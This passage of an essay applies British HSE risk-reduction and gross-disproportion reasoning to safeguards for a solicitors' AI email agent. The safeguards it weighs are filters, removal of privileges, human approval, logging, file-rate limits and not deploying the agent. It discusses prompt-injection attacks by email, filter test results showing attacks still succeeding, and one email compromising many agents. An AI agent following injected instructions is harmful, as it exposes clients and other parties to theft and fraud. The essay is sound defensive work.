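Approval scores 26.7 partly because it comes last, when there is little left to prevent. Measured against the original £500,000, as HSE's method requires, removing privileges scores 0.67 and approval scores 1.33:

| Safeguard (all figures assumed) | Against the starting position | After the safeguards before it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Removing privileges | 0.67 | 1.33 |
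| Approval of every action | 1.33 | 26.7 |

On the figures in the middle column, the firm could not refuse any of the three if the factor were 2 or more. It could not refuse them as a package either, because together they cost £740,000 and reduce the loss from £500,000 to £10,000, a ratio of cost to loss prevented of 1.5. If a regulator judged only the whole package, the firm would have to spend £400,000 a year on approvals that prevented £15,000 of loss.

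HSE's rule about choosing the lowest residual risk applies only "provided grossly disproportionate costs are not incurred". That condition is most sensibly applied to each part of a combination of safeguards. The firm would first compare every safeguard with the starting position, so that a cheap filter could not rule out a better safeguard, as passenger groups feared would happen with train protection. It would then take the full package and calculate how leaving out each part would change its losses and costs. Without approval, the yearly loss rises by £15,000 and the firm saves £400,000, a ratio of about 27. Without the removal of privileges, the loss rises by £90,000 and the firm saves £300,000, a ratio of 3.3. Without the filter, the loss rises by £10,000 and the firm saves £40,000, a ratio of 4. If a safeguard's cost must be more than 10 times its benefit to count as grossly disproportionate,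 the firm may leave out only approval.

This method gives the same answer whichever safeguard the firm considered first. It would also help a firm that introduced approval years ago and has since removed privileges from the agent. HSE lets a firm relax a safeguard when circumstances change, provided the risk stays as low as reasonably practicable, so the firm could stop requiring approval for every action.

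A firm that has not yet deployed its agent has no present situation to compare against. For new installations, HSE starts from an option known to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice, and asks whether the firm should go further. For a new email agent, that starting point would be a version with only the permissions it needs. Building in a limit from the start is also usually cheaper than adding it to an agent that staff already rely on. A regulator should therefore hold new agents to a stricter standard than those already running. The leniency towards existing agents should be temporary, because software is easier to replace than a chemical plant.

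### When attackers adapt

The filter's 50% is the least reliable figure in the table. In the stronger Shade test, Anthropic's filter reduced successful attempts against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. But at least one of the 200 attempts still worked in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the filter. The success rate per attempt matters if each attacker sends one email and gives up, but the number of scenarios breached matters more against a thief who keeps trying.

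If the filter prevents only 10% of the loss, it saves £50,000 and scores 0.8, so it is still worth having. Removing privileges would then prevent £405,000 of the remaining £450,000 loss. That safeguard now scores 0.74 instead of 1.33, so the firm would have to adopt it even under Hand's plain balance. A firm that overestimates its filter can therefore decide against removing privileges and lack that protection when the filter fails.

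Limits on privileges depend less on the attacker's skill, because no wording can make an agent open a file that ordinary software blocks it from opening. The firm can also check the 90% figure without knowing anything about attackers. It lists the ways an attack could cost money and adds up how much of the loss depends on the permissions it plans to remove. Attackers will still turn to whatever remains, such as corrupting the agent's drafts. If that reduces the 90% to 60%, removing privileges after the original filter scores 2, which is still well within a factor of 10.

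The conclusion that the firm doesn't need human approval for every action is less robust. It assumes two successful attacks a year before any safeguards, but attackers decide how many emails to send. With the 50% filter and a factor of 10, the firm would need human approval for every action if successful attacks before safeguards rose from two to six a year. With the 10% filter, it would need approval if they rose to three.

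### Large losses, shared failures and outsiders

An average loss of £250,000 leaves out the worst case, in which an attacker copies every client file the firm holds, at a cost of £50 million. If the chance of this is 1 in 200 each year, it adds £250,000 to the expected loss. Approval of every action then scores 17.8, and with a factor of 10 the firm may refuse it. If the chance is 1 in 50, it adds £1 million, the score falls to 8.9, and the firm may not refuse. A few years of records would not be enough to tell which probability is right. The firm would also go bankrupt long before it paid £50 million, so its clients would bear most of the loss.

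A limit on the number of files the agent can open in an hour removes the need to choose between the two figures. It reduces the harm in the worst case, however likely that case is, and it hardly interferes with the agent's work if the agent normally opens only a few files at a time.

The calculation also considers only one firm. If 10,000 firms use the same model with the same safeguards, each expects one successful attack every ten years. If these attacks are independent, about 1,000 firms are hit each year, or two or three a day. But the firms may all share one weakness. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. If a new method works against all 10,000 firms on the same day once every ten years, the average loss is still £250 million a year, but the firms lose £2.5 billion in one day. Banks could not trace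 that many payments at once, and insurers might not be able to pay.

No firm can see the difference in its own calculation, because each still expects to lose £25,000 a year. The provider can see how many customers depend on one model, and a regulator could require it to report that number and show how quickly it can warn those customers. Each firm can at least make sure that its most important limits do not depend on the model, and that it can switch the agent to read-only access within minutes.

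The result also depends on whose losses count. Suppose that only £50,000 of each £250,000 loss falls on the solicitors, and the rest falls on clients and on buyers represented by other firms. A firm that counted only its own losses would start from £100,000 a year. After the filter, removing privileges would prevent £45,000 and would score 6.7 instead of 1.33. With a factor of 5, the firm could refuse the safeguard that those clients and buyers most needed. ETSI's reference to corporate risk tolerance allows this calculation, but the British test rules it out because it counts the risk to everyone the activity endangers.

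A client may pay lower fees because of the agent, but a buyer on the other side of the sale gains nothing and did not choose the firm. For people like her, the factor should be near the top of HSE's range. Averages can also hide the risk to these people. HSE therefore assesses the risk to a hypothetical person, such as a child who is always at home in the house nearest to a chemical plant. For the solicitors, that person might be a client in hiding whose new address is in her file. The firm should keep that file where the agent cannot open it.

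### When to leave the agent out

Not using the agent is also a safeguard, and the firm can test it in the same way. The agent saves £800,000 of staff time a year, and the filter and the removal of privileges cost £340,000, which leaves a gain of £460,000. Giving up the agent would prevent the remaining £25,000 of loss but forgo that gain. The ratio is 18.4, so the firm may use the agent. If the agent saved only £500,000, the gain would be £160,000 and the ratio 6.4, so with a factor of 10 the firm would have to leave the email to its staff.

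That slightly overstates the losses the firm would prevent by giving up the agent, because criminals deceive people too. If staff answering the same email would lose £15,000 a year to fraud, giving up the agent prevents only £10,000. The ratio for the less useful agent then rises to 16, so the firm could use it after all.

The result is harsher if the supplier offers no way to remove the agent's privileges. With only the filter, the agent's yearly gain is £760,000 and its yearly loss is £250,000, so the gain is about 3 times the loss. Adding approval of every action reduces the loss to £100,000, but it also reduces the gain to £360,000, which is 3.6 times the loss. With a factor of 10, the firm may not use the product in either case. The lack of a better safeguard on the market is no excuse, because the firm could buy a different product or do without one. If enough customers were in that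 position, suppliers would have a strong reason to build the missing control.

The firm should rule out some deployments without a calculation. It should not deploy an agent that could cause a loss above the regulator's upper limit for severe and irreversible harm, unless it can remove that possibility. It also should not deploy an agent if it cannot find out afterwards what the agent read and did, because it could not then notice an attack or learn from it.

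### What the firm should record, and when it should look again

The burden of proof would be on the firm, and it would be very hard to reconstruct its reasoning after a theft. It should therefore write down, before the agent starts work:

1. what the agent can read, open and send, and the worst that an attacker could do with all of it;
2. who would bear each kind of loss, including people who are not clients;
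3. every safeguard it considered, including narrower versions and not using the agent, with the cost of each and the loss it would prevent, both alone and in combination;
4. where each estimate came from, how wrong it could be, and whether the decision would change within that range;
5. the disproportion factor it used and why;
6. which model it tested, how strong the attacker was, how many attempts the attacker had, and whether the test used the firm's own settings;
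7. who accepted the remaining risk.

It also needs logs from the working agent, as ETSI requires. David C suggests logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly everything the model reads and writes, and watching for failed attempts to use tools, since an attacker will probably have to practise. Given the Fable 5.1 results, the logs should also show which model answered each request. The logs will contain clients' letters, so the firm has to protect them as carefully as the files themselves.

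On this calculation, the decision should be reopened if a safeguard becomes cheaper or an attack succeeds. If the cost of approving every action fell from £400,000 to £150,000, its ratio would fall to 10 and the firm could no longer refuse it. On the assumed figures, the chance of at least one successful attack in the first year is about 10%, and the chance of two is less than 1 in 200. The firm should therefore check its estimates after one successful attack and discard them after two.

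The firm should also reassess the risk whenever it gives the agent a new tool or a new source of email, and whenever the provider changes the model or the older model that stands in for it. ETSI advises developers to treat a major update as a new version and test its security again, and the firm running the system has as much reason to do so. If researchers publish an attack that works on the product, the firm should restrict the agent that day and recalculate the risk afterwards. Anthropic released three new models in the ten weeks to 9 November, so the firm's acceptance of the risk should lapse after a few months unless someone reviews the evidence and renews it.
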